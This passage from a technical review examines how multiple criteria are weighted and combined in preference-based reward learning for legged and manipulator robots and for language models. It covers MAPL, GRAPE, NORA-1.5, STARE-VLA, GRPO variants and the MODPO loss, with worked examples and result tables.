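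The last two rows have the same references. With only 100 pairs, the rise from 67% to 76% for stability could be due to chance, but the rise from 67% to 88% for velocity is much larger than chance would explain. The two rows differ in both the use of separate prompts and the use of repeated requests, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. Repeating requests made little difference to the policy. On flat ground, one request per pair led to nearly the same final return as several, and using more than three made no visible difference.

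The high accuracy on smoothness is unsurprising, because the prompt contains the summed change in joint commands and the number of stumbles. The language model mostly has to compare these numbers, which an engineer could have used directly in a reward function.

Another way to handle the ambiguity of an overall question is to let the judge decline to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) add the answer "incomparable" for pairs in which each trajectory is better on a different criterion. This records the conflict without separate questions, but they prove that no model that behaves sensibly for every possible answer has a convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

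### Walking performance

Chen and colleagues compared *MAPL* with three other rewards on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, using five seeds for each. The other rewards were the expert reward, code that a language model wrote from the same prompts, and the reward from LAPP, an earlier method that learns from a single overall preference.

*MAPL* matched the expert reward's velocity tracking on every terrain and exceeded it on some. The language model's code levelled off at lower returns, and LAPP failed to produce useful policies. The comparison puts LAPP at a disadvantage, because the original method adds its learned reward to a hand-designed one, and the researchers removed the hand-designed reward to compare all the methods on equal terms.

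The main measure was velocity tracking, adjusted for terrain difficulty. The expert reward also penalizes torque and joint acceleration, so it may trade some tracking for qualities this measure doesn't include. *MAPL* also did well on posture, keeping the robot's height, roll and pitch closer to their targets on flat ground than the expert reward did.

The researchers then trained policies on subsets of the three criteria, with three seeds and scores learned from the same 2,000 pairs.

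| Criteria in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Velocity | Return near zero |
| Stability | Slightly better control, little return |
| Smoothness | Learned, but with a low return |
| Velocity and stability | No improvement |
| Stability and smoothness | Faster than smoothness alone, similar final return |
| Velocity and smoothness | Faster than smoothness alone, higher final return |
| All three | Nearly twice the return of the best pair |

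Smoothness has the smallest weight on every terrain, yet training succeeded only with combinations of criteria that included it. Velocity and stability, the two criteria with large weights, were not enough without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothness suppresses oscillations in the robot's control. The smoothness prompt is also the only one that mentions stumbles, so dropping this criterion removes the penalties for both stumbling and jerky commands.

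Another test with three seeds varied the weight on each criterion. A wide range of large weights on velocity and stability led to high final returns, but large weights on smoothness led to low returns. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weights need little tuning as long as the more influential criteria get larger ones. But the ablation makes it unclear which criteria count as influential. An engineer who judged influence by the effect of removing a criterion would give smoothness a large weight, which the weight test indicates would make the policy worse. Smoothness seems to need a weight above zero but well below the others.

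### The scale of a learned score

A weight in *MAPL* multiplies a score whose scale depends on how the network learned it, whereas a weight in the expert reward multiplies a quantity with known units, such as squared vertical velocity.

Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, adding a constant to every state's score doesn't change the predicted preferences between trajectories of equal length. Drago and colleagues identify such shifts as the only ambiguity in the learned score when preference learning uses a single score. The constant could still affect a policy trained directly on the score. If attempts ended whenever the robot fell, a large positive constant would reward staying upright, and a large negative one would reward falling early. Training on the change in score removes the constant, which could account for part of the advantage of using the change in *MAPL*.

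The spread of the scores causes more trouble for the weights. If a judge prefers one trajectory to another with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels best when the score gap is

gap = log [p / (1 − p)]

The gap is 0 if the judge is evenly split, 2.2 at 90% consistency and 4.6 at 99%. If the judge always gives the same answer, no finite gap is large enough, so the loss keeps pushing the scores apart, as Lin and colleagues note. The final gap then depends on when training stops and on anything that limits the network's outputs.

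*The Missing Coefficients*, a paper on personalizing models, contains the general form of the problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the weights and the judge's noise level by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. For separate heads, let u_i be the underlying quality on criterion i and τ_i the noise in the judgments about it. An ideally trained head learns u_i / τ_i plus a constant. The exchange rate between criteria i and j then depends on

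(w_i / τ_i) / (w_j / τ_j)

instead of w_i / w_j. An engineer sets the weights, but the noise levels come from the judge.

As an illustration, if we treat each accuracy in the earlier table as the judge's consistency on a typical pair, the fitted gap would be 1.15 for stability (76%) and 3.89 for smoothness (98%). With weights of 1.0 and 0.1, stability would contribute 1.15 to the margin and smoothness 0.39, a ratio of about three to one, although the ratio of the weights is ten to one. This may partly explain why smoothness matters so much in the ablation.

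Under the same assumption, better prompts would also change the trade-off. Raising the accuracy on velocity from 67% to 88% would increase its fitted gap from 0.71 to 1.99, giving velocity almost three times as much influence at the same weight.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons from a judge who makes the random errors assumed by the Bradley–Terry model reveal how large the differences in score are, while comparisons from a judge who makes no errors reveal only the order of the scores. The result depends on the assumed form of the errors, and a language model's errors may not have that form.

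Separate questions also never require the judge to weigh one criterion against another. A choice between a faster trajectory and a smoother one gives some information about how much smoothness the judge would give up for speed. Separate answers about speed and smoothness don't provide this information, so the trade-off in *MAPL* comes from the chosen weights and how widely each criterion's scores happen to spread.

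The scores of individual states are even less certain. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out that a comparison constrains only the sum of the scores over a segment of a trajectory. Six states that score 1 each have the same sum as five states that score 0 followed by one that scores 6. If the reward is the change in score from one state to the next, the first segment gives no reward and the second gives a reward of 6 at the last step. Training on many different trajectories should narrow the possible scores, but the comparisons alone don't determine the score of each state. Their method instead updates the policy on whole segments, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks.

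The *MAPL* formula adds the heads' weighted raw outputs, so each update of the scoring network can change how much of a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another, even if the weights stay the same. Standardizing each head's scores on a fixed set of trajectories after every update would keep the weights comparable on that set.

### Tests on robot arms

Torne and colleagues also learned separate scores for manipulation, from human judgments on four real and two simulated tasks, but their main method gives the policy each score individually instead of adding them. One of their baselines averages the scores, but it also trains the policy differently, so its results don't isolate the effect of adding them.

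*Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robot manipulation, also learns from pairs of trajectories. Its prompt is only about which one makes more progress towards the task, so speed and gentleness don't get their own scores.

Chen and colleagues tested their combination of separate heads, fixed weights and change-in-score rewards only on the simulated Go2. They suggest that models that process images and touch could extend it to robots that handle objects while walking.

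## Ranking robot trajectories by a weighted score

*MAPL* trains the policy on the weighted score itself. An engineer who already has a pretrained VLA can instead use the score only to rank recorded attempts. Each DPO pair then consists of a high-scoring attempt as the preferred example and a low-scoring one as the rejected example.

In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues published *GRAPE*, an early version of this method for manipulation. They wanted the policy to learn from failures as well as successes, which supervised fine-tuning can't do because it only imitates successful demonstrations. They considered online reinforcement learning impractical for VLAs because it needs many new trajectories and an explicit reward.

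### How GRAPE scores an attempt

The starting policy is a supervised fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. It attempts each task five times. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, splits the task into stages. Putting a grape in a bowl, for example, becomes grasping the grape, moving it to the bowl and dropping it. Other vision models locate key points in the camera images, such as the centre of the grape. GPT-4o then writes a short Python function for each stage that computes a cost from these points.

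The functions depend on what the engineer wants to improve. In the published code for the grape task, the task-completion cost is the distance from the gripper to the grape or the bowl. The efficiency cost is the same distance divided by 0.01 and rounded down. In the moving stage, the safety cost is the sum of how far the gripper intrudes into a clearance of 0.1 around each obstacle. In the other two stages, the safety cost is 1 if the gripper isn't above its target and 0 if it is.

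Zhang and colleagues combine the stage costs C_1 to C_S into what they call the external reward:

R_ext = exp(−C_1) × exp(−C_2) × … × exp(−C_S)

They chose this formula over a plain sum because a bad early stage tends to spoil the later ones, but the formula doesn't give early stages more weight. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so R_ext equals exp(−(C_1 + … + C_S)), and a cost of 1 has the same effect in every stage. The exponential does change how far apart the rewards for different attempts are. Raising the total cost from 0 to 1 lowers the external reward by 0.63, while raising it from 3 to 4 lowers it by only 0.03.

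The complete score has three terms:

R = λ_1 R_self + λ_2 R_ext + λ_3 I_success

I_success is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. R_self is the log-likelihood of the trajectory, which is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy assigned to the recorded action at each step. It is highest for attempts typical of the current policy. The researchers include it because they think a better trajectory should score well with both an outside judge and the policy itself.

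### The scales of the three terms

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues set λ_1 = 0.01, λ_2 = 0.01 and λ_3 = 2, and write that these values make the three terms contribute comparably. Under their formula, however, the external reward contributes far less than a success does. All the costs in the published code are zero or more, so R_ext lies between 0 and 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the score, while a success adds 2, which is 200 times that maximum.

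The log-likelihood has no such limit. OpenVLA picks from a fixed set of action values, so the log-probability of each step is zero or negative, and the sum falls as the attempt gets longer. If the average is −3 per step, a 60-step attempt has a log-likelihood of −180 and an 80-step attempt has −240. After weighting, they differ by 0.6, which is 60 times the largest difference the external reward can make. The self-evaluation term therefore favours the shorter of two equally typical attempts, so it also acts as a speed criterion.

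With these weights, the stage costs can determine the order of two attempts only if both succeed or both fail and their log-likelihoods differ by less than one. Even then, the efficiency cost is unlikely to determine the order. If distances are in metres, a distance of five centimetres in each of three stages gives a total cost of 15 and an external reward of 0.0000003, so attempts with quite different paths all get a reward close to zero.

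### What the ranking keeps

The following example uses invented scores for three attempts at the grape task, P, Q and R. P and Q succeed, and R fails. P is typical of the policy but passes too close to an obstacle, while Q is less typical and has low stage costs. The last three columns give the total score at different values of λ_2, the weight on the external reward, with the other two weights held fixed.

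| Attempt | Log-likelihood | External reward | Success | λ_2 = 0.01 | λ_2 = 1 | λ_2 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −160 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Q | −190 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 8.10 |
| R | −120 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.20 | −0.70 | 3.80 |

If the engineer pairs the best attempt with the worst, the pair is P over R at the first setting, Q over R at the second and Q over P at the third. At the third setting, λ_2 = 10, DPO trains the policy to avoid P, which succeeded, and the training data omits R, which failed.

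Between these settings, most changes to the weight have no effect. P and Q tie when λ_2 is about 0.43, so raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.42 does not change the training pair, but raising it from 0.42 to 0.44 replaces the preferred attempt. If an engineer adjusts a weight and the robot's behavior stays the same, the adjustment may not have reordered any attempts.

The ranking also omits the size of the margin. At the first setting, P beats Q by 0.29 and R by 1.60, but DPO would treat both pairs alike. Because the formula always ranks a given pair the same way, training keeps pushing the implied scores apart even on the narrow pair, and P can end up as far from Q as from R.

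The choice of pairs can limit this problem. In the general algorithm, Zhang and colleagues pair each of the top m trajectories for a task with each of the bottom m, which gives m² pairs. In their experiments, they pair only the best and worst of five attempts at each task, which gives the widest available margin. But if all five attempts succeed in nearly the same way, that margin is narrow, and the pair still counts as much as a pair from another task that contrasts a success with a failure. The loss would have to change to reflect the size of the margin, for example by including an offset.

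### Results and ablation

The training sets were small. For the physical robot, Zhang and colleagues recorded 75 attempts at 15 tasks and kept the best and worst for each task, 30 in total. They then tested the policy on 30 tasks with ten attempts each. It succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, against 32.3% for the supervised model and 39.3% for a version of DPO that compares single steps instead of whole trajectories.

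In simulation, average success rose from 29.5% for the supervised model to 43.1%. Two more rounds of sampling, ranking and training raised it only to 44.9%. The researchers also changed the ranking to see what each term contributed:

| Ranking | Average success in simulation |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 43.1% |
| Without the log-likelihood | 38.6% |
| Without the external reward | 36.8% |
| Without the success indicator | 34.4% |
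| A random success over a random failure | 34.6% |

Random pairs use success as the only criterion, so the 8.5-point gap between the first and last rows suggests that it matters which success and which failure go into a pair. But part of the gap may come from missing data, because random pairing needs at least one success and one failure. At a success rate of 30%, all five attempts at a task would fail about one time in six.

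Removing the external reward lowered success by 6.3 points, more than removing the log-likelihood did. This is hard to explain, because the external reward can add at most 0.01 to the score. The code may scale the terms differently from the appendix, and chance could also account for some of the drop. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per task. If so, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, before counting variation between training runs. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence for using a combined score than for any claim about the relative importance of the terms.

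### Safety and efficiency variants

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the policy for different objectives. They lowered the threshold for collision costs to emphasize safety and the threshold for path costs to emphasize efficiency. These changes altered how the external reward is computed but kept the three weights fixed, so the variants don't show the effect of changing the weights.

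| Policy | Collisions, real | Steps, real | Success, real | Collisions, simulated | Steps, simulated | Success, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 53.3% | 142.3 | 34.6% | 66.5% | 72.7 | 27.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 146.1 | 54.3% | 46.0% | 74.5 | 37.0% |
| Efficiency | 58.5% | 125.8 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 64.9 | 38.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 131.7 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 70.2 | 42.5% |

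Each variant did best on its own objective in both settings, and all three succeeded more often than the supervised model. On the physical robot, the efficiency variant took fewer steps than the supervised model but collided more often (58.5% of attempts versus 53.3%), though it collided less often in simulation. The safety variant was slightly slower than the supervised model in both settings.

The paper's headline figures are a 37% reduction in collisions and an 11% reduction in steps, each an average of the relative reductions in the real and simulated tests. The two figures come from different policies, so they don't show whether one policy could achieve both reductions. The task-completion variant comes closest, since it beat the supervised model on all three measures in both settings, though it reduced collisions and steps by less than the variants specialized for those measures.

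In one test, the researchers put an obstacle between an object and its target. The supervised model failed, the task-completion variant succeeded but hit the obstacle, and the safety variant succeeded without a collision.

### The difficulty of making pairs

Later work also learned from ranked trajectories. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), for example, combines ranked trajectories with written statements about their quality. Other researchers questioned whether robots can supply suitable pairs.

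Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, argue that *GRAPE* is infeasible in real-world settings because it needs paired trajectories from the same starting conditions, and a robot's actions are often irreversible. A robot that has knocked over a bottle, for example, can't go back and try a different action. In their alternative, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The method labels the person's corrections as desirable and the ten robot actions before each intervention as undesirable. It learns from each labelled action separately, so it doesn't need pairs.

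On four simulated tasks, this method succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 40.5% for the starting policy and 41.5% for the trajectory-level loss from *GRAPE*. But Xia and colleagues chose the preferred and rejected trajectories by the timing of interventions, so their test evaluates the loss and provides little evidence about ranking by a weighted score.

### Ranking actions with a world model

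Another way to avoid the difficulty is to compare actions before the robot carries them out. In *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), the VLA proposes several short action sequences from one observation. A world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence, helps rank them. The candidates are easy to pair because they all start from the same observation.

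The score has two terms:

R_goal(a) = −‖ J(goal image) − W(current image, a) ‖₁

R_action(a) = −‖ a* − a ‖₁

R(a) = R_goal(a) + 0.5 R_action(a)

Here a is a candidate sequence, and a* is the sequence that a human demonstrator used at the same point. J turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image's content. W is the world model's prediction of the embedding after the robot carries out a. The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. The goal image shows either the end of the task or a subgoal a few steps ahead.

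The weighted sum combines two imperfect estimates of whether the actions will help to complete the task. The world model is noisy because it learned from limited data, and the distance to the demonstration penalizes good actions that the demonstrator didn't happen to choose. The score doesn't include speed or safety.

The weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that the demonstration has half the influence of the goal, because one distance is between image embeddings and the other between robot commands.

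Hung and colleagues rank the candidates and train with DPO. Their main action generator uses flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into actions and doesn't provide convenient probabilities for the loss. They replace each log-probability with the negative squared error of the generator's prediction, so training lowers the error on preferred actions relative to the error on rejected ones. As in *GRAPE*, they don't use the margin between the two weighted scores after ranking.

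The researchers tested several versions of the score. SimplerEnv and LIBERO are simulated manipulation benchmarks. The tests on the real arm used a model variant that generates actions as discrete tokens.

| Score used for ranking | SimplerEnv, matched visuals | SimplerEnv, varied visuals | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 77.9% | 70.7% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| Final goal | 76.4% | 72.5% | 95.0% | – |
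| Subgoal | 78.7% | 72.2% | – | – |
| Demonstrated action | 81.2% | 72.5% | 94.9% | 57.7% |
| Final goal and action | 82.8% | 71.9% | 94.8% | 61.5% |
| Subgoal and action | 79.0% | 73.0% | – | 70.0% |

No single score was best in every setting. Combining the final goal with the demonstrated action gave the best result with matched visuals but the worst result of the five trained models with varied visuals. On LIBERO, the combination did no better than either term alone, although differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points there mean little.

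The clearest evidence for combining the terms comes from a task in which the robot must move one object near another without hitting obstacles. Ranking by the final goal alone lowered success from 78.7% to 73.9%. Hung and colleagues suggest that this score ignores the implicit requirement to avoid obstacles. Ranking by both the final goal and the demonstrated action raised success to 88.0%, but the demonstrated action alone reached 86.0%.

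On the real arm, the subgoal and action score raised successes from 74 to 91 in 130 attempts. It also reduced the average number of action sequences the robot needed to grasp its target from 9.7 to 7.0, even though the score has no term for speed. The experiments compare scores with and without each term, so they don't show whether 0.5 is a better weight than, say, 0.1 or 2.

### Ranking stage by stage

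A whole-trajectory label gives no credit for the good parts of a failed attempt. If a robot grasps a cube perfectly and then drops it, the grasp is rejected along with the drop. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares trajectories one stage at a time. For picking and placing, the stages are reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Fixed rules detect the boundaries between stages, for instance when the robot lifts the object above a small height. A trajectory is compared at a given stage only if the robot completed the previous stage.

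Each stage has a cost ℓ_k, such as the average distance between the gripper and the object during reaching. The method subtracts this cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the usual DPO score:

q̂(τ_k) = q(τ_k) − λ ℓ_k(τ_k)

L = −(1/K) × sum over the K stages of log σ( β [ q̂(τ_k⁺) − q̂(τ_k⁻) ] )

Here τ_k is the part of a trajectory that belongs to stage k, and q is the log ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the steps of τ_k. The loss averages over all pairs and depends on the size of the cost difference, whereas *GRAPE* uses costs only for ranking.

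In the printed formula, a wide cost difference in favour of the preferred trajectory weakens the training signal, although Xu and colleagues write that the costs concentrate training on the stages where the two trajectories differ most. At the start of training, both values of q are zero. With β = λ = 1, the implied preference is then 50% if the costs are equal and 88% if the preferred trajectory's cost is lower by 2. DPO's training signal is proportional to the gap between the implied preference and 100%, so it falls from 50% to 12% of its maximum. The offset that Amini and colleagues use has the opposite sign and would strengthen the signal. Xu and colleagues don't report a value for λ, so the size of the effect in their experiments is unknown.

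They compared the method with *GRAPE* on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, and two simulated benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Supervised model | GRAPE | Stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

The stage-wise method had the highest average in every row. With π0.5, whole-trajectory training made the policy worse than the supervised model. In the first row, more than two thirds of the improvement over *GRAPE* came from stacking one block on another, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. A precise final stage matters most in this kind of task. The comparison changes both the split into stages and the cost penalty, so the gains don't show that the penalty helped.

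These results are also weak evidence about *GRAPE* as a ranking method, because Xu and colleagues labelled their pairs by cumulative reward, for example by preferring a success to a failure, rather than by *GRAPE*'s weighted sum of log-likelihood, stage costs and success.

Online reinforcement learning had a much larger effect than either kind of preference training. With extra rewards for progress within each stage, it brought the supervised OpenVLA model to 94.6% on SimplerEnv and 93.4% on ManiSkill3. Doing the stage-wise preference training beforehand raised these figures to 98.0% and 96.4%.

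### Using scores instead of ranks

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduces the computation needed for online training by removing the critic. The robot attempts the same scene several times, and each attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group, so the sizes of the reward differences can affect training. If success is the only criterion, a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail provides no training signal.

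Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, break these ties with a second criterion:

R = success + 0.2 × quality

Quality ranges from 0 to 1 and, in the main experiments, depends on the largest force the robot applies to any object other than its target. Failures score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so no failure can outrank a success. But in *GRAPE*, a failed attempt would outrank a successful one if its log-likelihood were more than about 200 higher.

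If the external rewards in the grape example measure quality, P, Q and R earn 1.02, 1.16 and 0.10. Deng and colleagues compute each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from its own, which gives 0.39, 0.60 and −0.99. Training then makes both successes, P and Q, more likely, and gives more weight to Q, the cleaner one.

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. The researchers omit this step because, when all attempts in a group have the same outcome, their scores differ only in the quality term, so dividing by the standard deviation would cancel that term's weight of 0.2.

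That cancellation affects *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which does divide by the standard deviation. Its reward multiplies the criteria instead of adding them:

R = success × (1 − 0.2 × average jerk)

A failed attempt gets no reward however smooth it is, so groups in which every attempt fails still provide no signal. When every attempt succeeds, the smoothest gets the highest advantage, but the weight cancels, so 0.02 would give the same advantages as 0.2. The weight, which Li and colleagues chose by grid search, therefore matters only in groups with both successes and failures. Its influence there is modest, because average jerk was around 0.4 in their tests, which gives a multiplier of 0.92. They report motion 13.8% smoother than with standard reinforcement learning. On one LIBERO suite, the success rate was 85.6%, compared with 84.5% for a success-only reward.

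On four simulated tasks, Deng and colleagues reached the same success rates as success-only GRPO with up to 56% fewer attempts. Their theoretical argument assumes that improving quality doesn't make success less likely. This assumption matters most in groups where every attempt has the same outcome, because the success terms cancel and only quality affects the update. If gentler motion made the robot drop things more often, training on those groups would make the policy fail more often, even though every success still scores higher than every failure.

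## Putting the weighted margin inside the training loss

GRPO uses the size of a score difference, but the robot has to keep making new attempts during training. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues developed for language models in 2023, also uses the size of the difference but trains on recorded pairs. A judge compares two trajectories on one criterion, and the loss includes the weighted margin on the other criteria as an offset. GRAPE uses the scores only to rank the trajectories.

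### Deriving the loss

The goal is the same as in reinforcement learning on a weighted sum with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The policy π should maximize

E [ w_1 r_1(τ) + … + w_n r_n(τ) − β log (π(τ) / π_ref(τ)) ]

where E is the average over the trajectories τ that π produces. As in ordinary DPO, the best policy π* satisfies

w_1 r_1(τ) + … + w_n r_n(τ) = β log [π*(τ) / π_ref(τ)] + β log Z

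Z is the hard-to-compute constant from the DPO derivation, so an engineer can't train on this equation directly.

Now pick one criterion, k, for which comparisons exist. Let S_rest(τ) be the weighted sum of all the other criteria. Moving it to the right-hand side and dividing by w_k gives

r_k(τ) = (1/w_k) { β log [π*(τ) / π_ref(τ)] + β log Z − S_rest(τ) }

Putting the difference r_k(τ⁺) − r_k(τ⁻) into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z, as in ordinary DPO. Two abbreviations keep the result short:

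h = log [π(τ⁺) / π_ref(τ⁺)] − log [π(τ⁻) / π_ref(τ⁻)]

M_rest = S_rest(τ⁺) − S_rest(τ⁻)

The first is how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred trajectory, and the second is the weighted margin on the other criteria. The MODPO loss is

L = −E [ log σ( (β/w_k) h − (1/w_k) M_rest ) ]

The offset is M_rest / w_k. If criterion k has all the weight, the offset is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. The scores on the other criteria come from a formula or a reward model trained beforehand, and they stay fixed during training. The code is only two lines longer than DPO's.

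If the sign before the offset were plus instead of minus, as in the printed stage-by-stage loss of Xu and colleagues, the ideal policy would favour higher costs.

### A robot example

Suppose a robot arm is trained for speed and safety, each with a weight of 0.5, and a judge compares trajectories on speed. In one pair, the faster trajectory is 2 units worse on safety, so M_rest is −1 and the offset is −2. At the start of training h is zero, so the number inside σ is +2, which gives the judge's preference a probability of about 88%. The gradient is proportional to the remaining 12%.

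If the faster trajectory is instead 2 units better on safety, the number inside σ is −2 and the gradient factor is 0.88. With plain DPO, the factor would start at 0.5 for both pairs. The next table gives the starting factor for other weights.

| Weight on speed | Weight on safety | Faster one is 2 units less safe | Faster one is 2 units safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
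| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

The full gradient also contains β/w_k, which is the same for every pair and so doesn't affect their relative influence.

*ReNCE* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, adds a reward-based margin partly for this early effect. Without the margin, all the implied scores are zero at the start, so training doesn't distinguish a nearly correct answer from a bad one.

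### How safety can outweigh speed

Even with a factor of 0.12, the gradient on this pair makes the faster trajectory more likely. The policy can learn to favour the slower, safer one only because the judge is inconsistent.

Say the faster trajectory leads by 1 unit of speed. The Bradley–Terry model then has the judge pick it 73% of the time and the slower one 27% of the time. When the judge picks the slower one, the preferred trajectory is the safer one, so the factor is 0.88. The average push is 0.73 × 0.12 = 0.09 towards the faster trajectory and 0.27 × 0.88 = 0.24 towards the slower one. The policy therefore moves towards the slower one, and it stops when

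βh = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

which is the full weighted margin. The same holds in general. Training fits the judge's choices best when the number inside σ equals r_k(τ⁺) − r_k(τ⁻), and rearranging gives βh = M, the margin on all the criteria together. Zhou and colleagues prove that building the offset into the loss doesn't rule out any reward function for criterion k. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the ideal solution is therefore the same as for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum.

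This is a problem for robots because labels for which trajectory is faster can come from timing, so they always agree. When every label agrees, training keeps pushing the implied scores apart, as it does for GRAPE's pairs, and a finite offset can only delay this. Given enough training on such a pair, the faster trajectory would be preferred at any positive weight on speed, however dangerous it was. In practice, training stops early and similar pairs share the same network, so the result would be less extreme, but it still wouldn't reliably reflect the weights.

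Zhou and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the problem, although they designed it for datasets without comparisons. The engineer puts every criterion into the offset, including speed, and labels each pair at random:

L = −E [ log σ( βh − M ) ]

The random labels favour neither trajectory, and the loss is lowest when βh equals M. In the cup example, contact weights of 6 and 60 produced the same DPO pair, but this loss would train the policy toward a margin of −2 for a weight of 6 and −56 for a weight of 60. This variant looks like the better choice for criteria that a robot can measure.

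### When the compared criterion has little weight

As w_k approaches zero, both terms inside σ grow. A pair then adds almost nothing to the loss if βh is above M_rest, and roughly the shortfall divided by w_k if βh is below it. When the data contain labels in both directions, these penalties hold βh at M_rest, so the comparisons on criterion k still supply pairs but no longer influence the trade-off. This is the right limit, but training becomes harder as w_k shrinks. At w_k = 0.1, each update is ten times as large as at w_k = 1 for the same gradient factor, and that factor is close to 0 or 1 for most pairs.

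The formula divides by the weight, so it is undefined when the weight is exactly zero. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues had already trained a language model by DPO on harmlessness alone and used its log-ratios as the harmlessness score, so they also used that model as the policy for a helpfulness weight of zero. In their question-answering experiments, the smallest weight was 0.1.

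An engineer can avoid small values of w_k by collecting comparisons on a criterion with a large weight. Otherwise, the choice of criterion may not matter much. When the researchers varied which criterion supplied the comparisons and how they modelled the other one, no version was clearly best.

### Fixed and adaptive target margins

Other methods subtract an offset that has nothing to do with a second criterion. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* writes several of them as

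L = −E [ log σ( s⁺ − s⁻ − γ ) ]

where s is the score that the policy implies and γ is a fixed target margin. In SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, s is β times the average log-probability per token. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) sets out this loss for language models that plan a robot's tasks. IPO, another variant, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, and every pair then has the same target of one half.

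A single target applies equally to near ties and lopsided comparisons. It is also awkward to tune, because changing β changes the size of the implied scores. *ξ-DPO* (2026) therefore rescales the gap between the two scores to between −1 and 1, so an engineer can choose the target from the gaps at the start of training.

Two methods from 2025 adjust the signal for each pair, but in opposite directions. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* raises the target where the policy separates the two answers clearly and lowers it for near ties, on the grounds that near ties often have unreliable labels. It improved on other methods by an average of 4.4% on language-model benchmarks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) first trains a reward model to estimate each margin, then strengthens the signal from narrow pairs and weakens it for wide ones, because obvious pairs teach the policy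 little and make it overconfident. On a task of writing text with positive sentiment, it beat the next-best method by 33.3% with high-quality data and 10.5% with low-quality data. The smaller gain with worse data suggests that narrow pairs are worth emphasizing mainly when their labels are reliable. The two methods were tested on different tasks and models, so the results don't show which approach is better.

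The strength of a preference can also come from the judge. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives margins from judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) instead computes a margin from the reference policy, which is larger when both answers are improbable.

A positive target margin only changes how far training separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. MODPO's offset can have either sign and can change which trajectory the policy favours.

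*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) instead handles disagreement between scores and labels by reweighting each pair. Pairs whose score agrees with the label keep their full weight, and conflicting pairs get less. The paper derives a threshold for the conflicting pairs' average weight. If the average is below it, the agreeing pairs repair more damage than the conflicting pairs cause. If the estimated threshold is 1 or more, the method leaves DPO unchanged. In the robot example, MODPO cuts the conflicting pair's starting factor to about a quarter of its DPO value, but also raises the agreeing pair's factor by three quarters.

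### Results with language models

The main tests of MODPO come from its original paper, which used models with seven billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum. In the safety task, models answered provocative prompts, and reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. MODPO's trade-offs between the two were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily become harmless by refusing to answer.

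MODPO also outperformed two simpler uses of DPO. One trains a separate model for each criterion and averages their parameters. The other trains one model on a weighted sum of the DPO losses for the two criteria.

In the question-answering task, the researchers combined people's overall preferences with scores for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO again did better than reinforcement learning when the policies had moved about equally far from the reference policy. When overall preference had a small weight, some models learned to avoid factual errors by copying whole passages from the source text.

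The savings in computation were large:

| Task | MODPO, GPU hours per model | Reinforcement learning, GPU hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

These figures are for one setting of the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that MODPO can reuse its reward models for new weights but has to train a new policy each time. The evaluations relied on automatic judges, and no experiment had more than three criteria.

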